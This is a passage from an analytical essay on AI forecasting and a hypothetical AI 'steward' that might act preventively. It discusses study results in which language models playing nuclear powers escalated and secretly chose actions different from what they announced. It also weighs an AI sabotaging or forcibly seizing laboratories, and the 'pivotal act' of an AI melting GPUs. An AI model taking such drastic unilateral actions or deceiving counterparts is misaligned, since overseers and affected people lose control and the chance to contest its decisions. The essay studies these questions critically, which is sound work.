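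To answer its question about bombing the plant, A must forecast what its own action would cause. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post based on conversations with experts at the Forecasting Research Institute, describes this kind of forecasting as an unsolved problem. About a year before the post, the institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse when they had to estimate how one event would change the chance of another. Its researchers are now testing causal forecasts in a computer strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows. Historians can't replay 1981 without Israel's raid on Osirak, so they still disagree about whether it delayed an Iraqi bomb.

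### Would AI have avoided the Iraq mistake?

Government files already held some of the information that analysts lacked about Iraq, such as the dimensions of its rocket tubes. Current AI systems are very good at finding such details. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes the company's software reading election results in Amharic and searching Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. With access to the agencies' files, a system like this would probably have matched the aluminium tubes to the rockets.

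Iraq destroyed some weapons without keeping records, so even a good AI forecaster would probably have thought it likely that Iraq had some chemical weapons. But if the forecaster had estimated the chance at 60 or 70 percent, policymakers would have seen how much they could learn by giving the inspectors more time.

Software could also catch some lies. It would have flagged the wrong day of the week in one of the forged Niger documents. But a forger with the same software would have corrected the date, and an informant could use AI to remove contradictions from his story before he told it. Detecting a contradiction is also not enough. Analysts saw the wall that contradicted Curveball's story and explained it away, and an AI that started out nearly certain that Iraq was hiding weapons might have done the same.

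An ambiguous adversary is harder to deal with, especially if he is undecided. If B's leaders are building a weapon but have not decided whether to use it, the best possible forecast might put the chance of an attack at 30 percent, however much A learns about them. B may also change its plans when it sees A preparing to strike. Weather forecasts become useless after about 15 days because the atmosphere is chaotic, and nobody knows the equivalent limit for politics. Better AI might reduce A's uncertainty about B, or it might show that much of it cannot be removed.

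Shared assumptions could become a bigger problem with AI. If A asks a hundred copies of one model and they all predict an attack, it learns little more than it would from one copy. In the earlier example, an alarm had an 8 percent chance of being right, which rose to about 65 percent when three independent systems agreed. With three identical systems, the chance would stay at 8 percent. Different models can share mistakes too. When researchers had leading models predict the results of a football tournament in 2026, the models agreed with one another far more often than they were right, and a majority vote did not improve the predictions.

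A majority of experts can also be wrong. Dipert recalls that in 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower was almost alone among his advisers in believing that the United States could deter the Soviet Union, and he thinks events proved Eisenhower right. An AI that had learned mainly from the advisers' opinions might have agreed with them.

Forecasts of AI itself are a current example. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would that year solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, and the blog counts this as another failure. One explanation is that forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before, which works badly in a fast-changing field. Others attribute the misses to a single run of bad luck, because progress in one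 area of AI tends to come with progress in others. If the first explanation is right, an AI steward would have a serious problem, since many of the dangers it would watch for would come from new technology.

Finally, AI could relieve some of the political pressure on analysts, because software has no career to protect. But officials would still choose which system to ask and how to word the question. If each attempt had a 10 percent chance of producing the answer they wanted, ten attempts would give them about a 65 percent chance of getting it. Officials could also influence the answer long before a crisis. In *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, Lubin (2025) argues that people who develop military AI build policy aims, legal interpretations and value judgements into it in peacetime. One such choice is how many false alarms to accept for each real threat the system catches.

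AI does have one advantage over human analysts. A government could keep every question and answer, and an outside reviewer could reword the questions and run the system again to see whether the answers changed. The Silberman-Robb commission had to ask analysts whether they had given in to pressure, which was a much weaker test.

### What AI models did in simulated crises

In 2019 the legal scholars Ashley Deeks, Noam Lubell and Daragh Murray predicted that governments would inevitably use machine learning to help decide when to use force, for instance by estimating whether an attack was imminent. They thought this could make some decisions more accurate but expected some states to misuse it. Sarah Logan, a scholar of international relations, later warned that language models could worsen familiar weaknesses in intelligence analysis. Governments have begun to buy AI forecasts. The startup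 Mantic, for example, has worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues compared the decisions of language models with those of national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers described the scenario.

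*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports a longer experiment, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. All three models now have more capable successors. On each turn, both players assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's next move. They then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. Their options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and occasionally a random accident made an action more severe than the player had chosen.

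The table shows the share of games in which each model reached three levels of escalation.

| Model | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war only through accidents, though it had already chosen extreme actions. Gemini once chose all-out war deliberately. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when it was losing.

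The models usually forecast one another fairly well. Claude's forecasts missed by an average of 85 points on an escalation scale that went up to 1,000. But some of the worst mistakes came just before the most serious attacks. In one game with a deadline, after GPT-5.2 had shown restraint for 18 turns, Gemini predicted a conventional mobilization, citing its opponent's habit of threatening more than it carried out. GPT-5.2 instead ordered a large nuclear campaign, which an accident turned into all-out war. In another game, Gemini wrote that its opponent might be using empty threats to hide preparations for a real strike, yet it still predicted only another threat.

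Gemini missed an attack, while the analysts assessing Iraq imagined one, but both relied too much on past behaviour. Saddam had hidden weapons before, so analysts assumed he was still hiding them. GPT-5.2 had held back before, so Gemini predicted that it would hold back again, although the approaching deadline had given it a strong reason to change. A more suspicious forecaster would catch more attacks like this one but also raise more false alarms.

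These games are better evidence of how forecasts can fail than of how often AI would recommend a real war. Payne told the models to play national leaders, some of them risk-takers, and a model playing a ruthless leader may act differently from one advising a government. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios from the open-ended games, so, as Payne acknowledges, the deadlines may not explain all of the change in behaviour.

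### How many cases would show that an AI is reliable?

An AI that has correctly cleared all 50 harmless states it assessed could still be one that raises a false alarm in 5 percent of harmless cases. An AI with that error rate would have about an 8 percent chance of clearing all 50.

To be 95 percent confident that the false-alarm rate is below 1 percent, A would need about 300 harmless cases without an error, because an AI with a rate of exactly 1 percent would have just under a 5 percent chance of getting 299 such cases right in a row. If the AI made one error, A would need about 475 cases. A would need about 1,500 cases without an error to show that the rate is below 0.2 percent, the figure it needed earlier for nine in ten of its alarms to be real.

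The historical record does not contain nearly that many. Reiter counted only twenty-four preventive attacks on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes in about sixty years. Even if all twenty-four targets had been harmless and an AI had cleared every one, its false-alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as 12 percent. But many of the programmes were real, and those cases could not be used to measure false alarms.

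Old cases are also a poor test for a model whose training data includes how they ended. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites research showing that a model told to forget later events does not behave like one that was never trained on them. Developers could run a fairer test by training a model only on documents from before March 2003 and asking it about Iraq, but that would still be only one case.

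A good record on ordinary questions is some evidence that an AI will also judge wars well. Such a record is much easier to get than a record on wars, since a single Metaculus tournament in spring 2026 scored forecasts on 297 questions. But an AI might be accurate overall and still be unreliable on the questions that matter most. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on forecasting platforms. The crowd's probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

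An AI that makes fewer mistakes than the CIA could still be too unreliable to justify a war that would kill 200,000 people. A president would be foolish to ignore such an AI, and has reason to listen to it before the CIA. But justifying the war takes stronger evidence of reliability, so it makes sense to ask for 300 perfect cases, even if that may seem unfair when no human intelligence agency has ever had to produce them.

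A government could build a better record by using the AI's warnings to direct inspections. Blix's teams visited 411 sites in Iraq in less than four months. If an AI had predicted what they would find at each site, including some it considered harmless, its developers would have had hundreds of results to check it against. Those results would not have been fully independent, because Iraq controlled all the sites and might have deceived inspectors in the same way at many of them. Nor would they have shown whether the AI could predict a decision to attack. But they would have tested its claims about weapons before the invasion, and Iraq's alleged weapons were the main public argument for the war.

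## Would the moral objections hold against an AI steward that acts early?

Most moral objections to preventive war would also hold against an AI steward that used force years before a danger took shape. They are much weaker against a steward that acted early by warning people, persuading them or helping governments to regulate. A system that can foresee a danger ten years ahead will usually have time to try all three. The hardest cases are catastrophes that would arrive with almost no warning.

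### Inventions that leave no time to react

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* makes the best case for acting before a danger appears. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. As an example, Bostrom imagines that in 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard found a way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He thinks humanity was lucky that real nuclear bombs need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce.

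His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world changes three of its present features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law.
- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict.
- People have very different motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

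Bostrom uses "devastation" to mean something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

If Bostrom is right, waiting until a threat is imminent could be fatal. He describes a laboratory that publishes a result and a blogger who then explains how anyone could use it for mass killing. The world might have only hours or days to respond, while an international agreement can take decades to negotiate. The response might even have to start before the danger became public, if people deny the danger or if nobody can explain it without spreading the dangerous knowledge. Threats of punishment would not be enough, because if even one person in a million cannot be deterred, that is about 8,000 people worldwide.

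The economist Robin Hanson replied in a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that he had not yet seen data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. He also worried that "bad cases make bad law". His request for data is fair, although a black ball could appear without any earlier trend. His second point is more troubling for a steward, because a rule designed for the worst invention imaginable would also apply to thousands of ordinary ones.

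Bostrom's argument shows that people may need to prepare early, but it doesn't show that anyone should use force early. For biotechnology, he suggests background checks in some laboratories, closer tracking of materials, and a few well-monitored companies that make DNA to order, so that customers don't need their own machines. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, proposes a map of possible technologies that would show the dangers in advance. A good map would give people more time to use mild measures.

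### A laboratory that has done nothing wrong

Suppose the steward is watching a lawful university research programme on how viruses spread. Nobody in the programme means harm, but the steward forecasts a 10 percent chance that in ten years a small group will use the programme's methods to start a pandemic that kills 1.2 billion people, or 15 percent of everyone alive. The researchers expect to publish the crucial method in six years, and nobody will be able to withdraw it afterwards.

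The steward has several options. The figures are invented for illustration.

| Option | Share of the risk removed | People killed |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the researchers and persuade them to use safer methods | 20% | 0 |
| Help governments regulate the research | 60% | 0 |
| Secretly sabotage the experiments | 30%, because the researchers would repeat them | 5, in accidents |
| Seize the laboratories by force | 70% | 300 |

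None of the tests for first strikes rules out a warning or honest persuasion, since neither uses force. Regulation relies on force in the end, because the police may close a laboratory that disobeys. But researchers can object before a government makes a rule, and a court can overturn it.

Webster's formula would rule out sabotage and seizure today, because the steward has years to deliberate and a choice of means. It would permit force if a group had grown the virus and was about to release it. Read literally, though, the formula might never permit a very fast AI to act, because the AI could deliberate at length even in the final second. A steward would therefore need Westlake's correction, that time to think should matter only if thinking could change the decision.

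Walzer allows a first strike only when someone has shown an intent to injure, is actively preparing to do it, and waiting would greatly increase the risk. Waiting until after publication would meet the third condition, but the researchers have neither shown such an intent nor prepared to harm anyone, and the people who may someday misuse their work may not yet intend to. Walzer's later allowance for preventive force short of war doesn't justify the steward in acting early either, because he meant it for use against brutal governments with a record of aggression or massacre.

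McMahan's theory could eventually permit the seizure. The researchers are not liable to be killed, because they haven't planned or decided to hurt anyone. If the steward showed them convincing evidence and they carried on, they would share some responsibility for the danger. That might justify confiscating their samples, but it would hardly justify killing them. However, McMahan accepts that a nearly apocalyptic danger can justify killing people who are not liable, as the lesser evil. A 10 percent chance of losing 1.2 billion people amounts to 120 million expected deaths, which is probably grave enough to qualify.

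The seizure would still have to be necessary, and it is not while regulation could do almost as much good without killing anyone. If every government had refused to act and publication was a week away, the steward would have a much stronger case, but it would still wrong the people it killed.

Luban would forbid the seizure, because a university is not a rogue state and the steward's forecast of 10 percent is far below the 80 percent he offered as a threshold. He would also let only the threatened party act. The steward itself may not be in danger from a virus, but it acts on behalf of everyone who is, so it is less of an outsider than the third parties Luban wanted to exclude. His threshold is harder to defend here, because a steward that waited for 80 percent could have to accept as many as 960 million expected deaths before using any force.

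Buchanan and Keohane might let the steward act on a lower probability if it first showed its evidence to an outside body and accepted a review afterwards. But their procedure depends on penalties, and an AI might not care about losing money. People could instead reduce its powers or switch it off, if they still could. The steward would also have to be careful with its evidence, which might teach the reviewers, or anyone spying on them, how to make the virus.

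### Gentler means and wider control

A state that fears a foreign weapons plant often has few options between sanctions and bombs. A very capable steward might have many more. It could find a safer way for the researchers to answer the same scientific question, or speed up vaccines, air filters and disease monitoring so that an outbreak would kill fewer people. If it had to use force, it might be able to disable equipment without hurting anyone.

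These abilities make it easier for the steward to keep its force proportionate, but harder to show that force is necessary, because it would have to explain why each gentler method would fail. A system that can foresee a pandemic ten years ahead could probably find a better way to prevent it than raiding a university.

Gentle methods can still do great harm if the steward applies them to everybody. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which each person wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI software analyzes the recordings and alerts an officer if it detects anything suspicious. At about $140 per person a year, he calculates, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 percent of its economic output. The tags would kill nobody, so counting only deaths would leave out any harm they did. But Bostrom acknowledges that they could protect despots from rebellion and leave people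 with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide. He says he has not weighed such drawbacks against the benefits.

He also mentions locking people up when unreliable signs suggest a more than 1 percent chance that they will try to destroy a city. He expects that after several cities had been destroyed, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. McMahan thought that confining a boy who was more than 99 percent likely to become a killer would be an injustice, even if it was permissible. A steward that confined people over a 1 percent risk would inflict that injustice on a vast number of people who would never have hurt anyone. The steward therefore has to count lost freedom as well as lost lives when it judges whether acting early is proportionate.

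### One judge with no equal

A steward without rivals would not set off the wars of mutual suspicion that Luban and Shue feared. It would also reduce the number of judges who could make a mistake. In the earlier example of ten states, a single steward with the same error rate would cut the chance of a wrongful attack from 40 percent to 5 percent.

But requiring three of the ten states to agree brought it down to about 1 percent. A steward has no independent colleagues whose agreement could be required. It could consult copies of itself, but they would probably share its mistakes, and nobody could stop it by force if it was wrong. Bostrom notes that one dominant superpower could in theory meet the demands of his hypothesis by imposing a solution on everyone else in an emergency, even by means that were not fully legitimate. He also warns that a world government would be a single point of failure,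 because if it went wrong it might never allow people to try anything better.

Some of the mutual fear would return in another form. Researchers who expected the steward to sabotage them would have a reason to work in secret, even if their work was harmless. The steward would then know less about them, and might find their secrecy suspicious.

### When almost any probability is enough

The expected-harm calculation gives the steward far too much freedom when the possible catastrophe is so large. In the pathogen case, seizure would remove 70 percent of the risk and regulation 60 percent, but seizure would kill 300 more people. By the earlier formula, seizure would save lives on balance if the chance of the pandemic was greater than

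300 / (0.1 × 1,200,000,000)

This is one in 400,000, which is low enough for the steward to justify raiding almost any virus laboratory.

Suppose that 1,000 laboratories each had a one in 100,000 chance of leading to such a pandemic, and that seizing them all would kill 300,000 people. The calculation would favor the raids, because on average they would save 1.2 million more lives than regulation would. But there is about a 99 percent chance that none of the laboratories would ever have led to a pandemic. It is very hard to believe that the steward would be right to kill those people, even if its arithmetic is correct. They have done nothing to lose their rights, and their deaths would almost certainly make nobody safer.

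The calculation also changes if it includes how governments might respond to the seizure. Suppose there was a 1 percent chance that they would start a war that killed as many people as the pandemic. This would add 12 million expected deaths and raise the required probability from one in 400,000 to about 10 percent, which is what the steward forecast. The case for seizure would then depend on whether the risk of war was slightly above or below 1 percent. The steward would have little evidence about that, because no AI has ever seized a country's laboratories.

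### Reasons that nobody else can check

If the steward orders the researchers to stop, it may be unable to tell them why. Bostrom's imaginary Szilard faces this problem when he tries to keep other physicists from publishing. They have little reason to listen unless he explains the danger, but explaining it would spread the knowledge he wants to suppress. The steward's forecast might also rest on so much information that no human could follow it.

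People inside the laboratory would then be unable to tell whether the steward was right. Governments asked the public for similar trust in their secret intelligence on Iraq. People who are about to lose their work or their lives have a strong claim to a reason that someone other than the steward has checked.

Bostrom suggests "structured transparency" as a partial solution. Several independent parties would have to give permission before a surveillance system could operate, and each would see only the information it needed. In the pathogen case, a few trusted biologists could check in secret whether the method would make a deadly virus easy to produce. They would be much less able to check whether somebody would use it in ten years. So they might reasonably approve limits on publication, since the case for those depends mostly on the biology, but refuse a deadly raid.

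### Would others attack the steward first?

A steward powerful enough to seize laboratories anywhere would frighten governments that did not control it. Some might attack it while it was still being built, much as Israel attacked the reactor at Osirak.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a version of this danger in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other. Any state that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance would face preventive sabotage by its rivals, as *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) summarizes the idea. The proposal's defenders say they are describing a situation that may soon exist and are not calling for attacks, but they do want to turn that situation into a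 stable form of deterrence.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists forms the sabotage might take, from cyberattacks or corrupting the AI model to, in extreme cases, destroying data centres or the supply of chips. Each side would need to be able to see what the other was building and sabotage it, and the paper expresses hope that governments could improve both abilities. Under such an arrangement, one country could not safely build a steward alone. The major powers would have to build it together or at least agree not to sabotage it.

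*Against racing to AGI* (2025) doubts that the arrangement would last. It can deter only leaders who know about it and believe in it, and there will always be some who don't. Better chips and algorithms would also keep changing what an AI project needs, so the deterrence would probably be temporary. The paper adds that several years of stable deterrence might make advanced AI more dangerous, because states would want systems that strongly favoured their own side and policed its rivals. But it concedes that an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of escalation.

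An attack may also make a country harder to monitor. After the strikes on Iran, inspectors knew much less about its uranium than before. A government whose data centre had been attacked would likewise have good reason to hide the next one, and its rivals would then lose the visibility that the arrangement depends on.

Others would prefer not to rely on threats at all. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances between rivals and greater resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prepare to withstand whatever happens, rather than try to win the race or restrict AI progress. This is like preparing for a pandemic with vaccines and air filters. Resilience works whoever the attacker is and threatens nobody, but it is less convincing against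 a catastrophe that people could not survive.

How likely is a preventive attack on an AI project? Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They studied artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which they define as AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. The newsletter Import AI quotes the four variables in their framework from a later version published by RAND:

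- what kind of shift in the balance of power leaders expect
- how well the possible preventive measures would work
- how much those measures would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

A steward would do badly on the first variable, since it could shift power quickly and perhaps permanently. It might do better on the last if many countries shared control of it and trusted it to leave them alone. Much of the risk therefore depends on what foreign leaders believe about the steward, which its builders can influence but not determine.

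Burdette and Demelash also found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The same risk applies to the steward. If another country began to build a similar system, the steward might see it as one more dangerous research programme and want to stop it, when the country might only want protection from a steward it had no reason to trust.

### Why a promise might not keep the peace

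Even if both sides would prefer peace, a rapid change in power can lead them to war. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* explains this with a bargaining model in which two sides are dividing something valuable. War would destroy part of it, so there is normally some division that both would prefer to fighting.

Suppose State B has a 50 percent chance of defeating an AI today, and war would destroy 20 percent of what they are fighting over. War is worth 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 percent of the total, to B. If the AI offers B half, B should accept. But suppose the AI is improving so fast that in five years B's chance of winning will be only 5 percent. War will then be worth 4 percent to B. The AI could break its promise of half and offer 5 percent, and B would be better off accepting than fighting. If B foresees this, it may attack now, and the AI may strike first because it expects that attack.

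Some obvious compromises make the problem worse because they change both sides' bargaining positions in the next dispute. For example, the AI would become weaker if it agreed that people may switch it off, and stronger if people agreed that it may improve itself. Goldstein's remedies include measuring AI abilities better, so that the two sides agree on who would win, and limiting how fast those abilities grow. He would also consider giving AI systems property rights and a place in democratic institutions, so that they have more to lose from war.

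Goldstein is writing about AI systems whose goals conflict with humanity's and whose power is roughly equal to ours. An aligned steward would not want to break its promise to B, but B may be unable to tell it from one that is only pretending to be aligned. Alignment therefore protects the steward from a preventive attack only if other people can verify it.

Goldstein excludes systems much stronger than humanity, because they would lose so little in a conflict that bargaining hardly matters. A steward would therefore be in most danger of preventive attack while it was strong enough to worry governments but still weak enough for them to defeat. The essays in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025) consider whether the uncertain period before AGI is more dangerous than the race itself. For a steward, that early period would matter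 most. Slower growth would give governments time to test it, but would also leave the world unprotected for longer if a real black ball appeared.

### The dispute over a "pivotal act"

Some people who worry about AI have considered much more drastic early action. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the dangers of advanced AI, calls an action that would decisively improve humanity's long-term prospects a "pivotal act". His usual example is an AI that melts the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI systems, so that nobody can build a superintelligence that escapes human control. This would be preventive force against every AI developer, including those who intended no harm. *Superintelligence Strategy* contrasts its own proposal with such plans.

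Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that planning a pivotal act does harm long before anyone carries it out. A company that intends to shut down its competitors by force gives them a reason to fear it, race against it and refuse to cooperate on safety, and gives governments a reason to stop it. Critch would rather have developers use their AI systems to demonstrate the danger and let the rest of the world decide how to enforce limits.

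Yudkowsky and others who share his view reply that the rest of the world probably won't act in time. They point out that governments failed to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous even after the Covid-19 pandemic. They also argue that persuading most developers isn't enough if a single uncontrolled system could kill everyone. Their definition of a pivotal act doesn't require violence or secrecy, although it is hard to imagine carrying out the best-known example without one or the other.

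The reply is strongest when a catastrophe is close and governments have clearly refused to prevent it. Force would also come much closer to meeting the traditional tests by then. Years earlier, the slowness of governments doesn't show that they will fail to prevent the catastrophe, and it is a reason to start persuading them sooner. Critch's objection is strongest in those early years, because a secret plan for force then has the most time to frighten people. Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models also favours caution, telling them to raise concerns or decline to continue rather than take drastic action on their own.

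A steward with a public mandate could avoid causing some of the fear that Critch describes. In the pathogen case, governments and scientists could agree years in advance what evidence would be enough to close the laboratories, who would have to confirm it, and who would carry out the closure. The researchers would then know what the steward might do and how to challenge it. If the emergency came within days, the decision could still be quick, but the steward would not make it alone.
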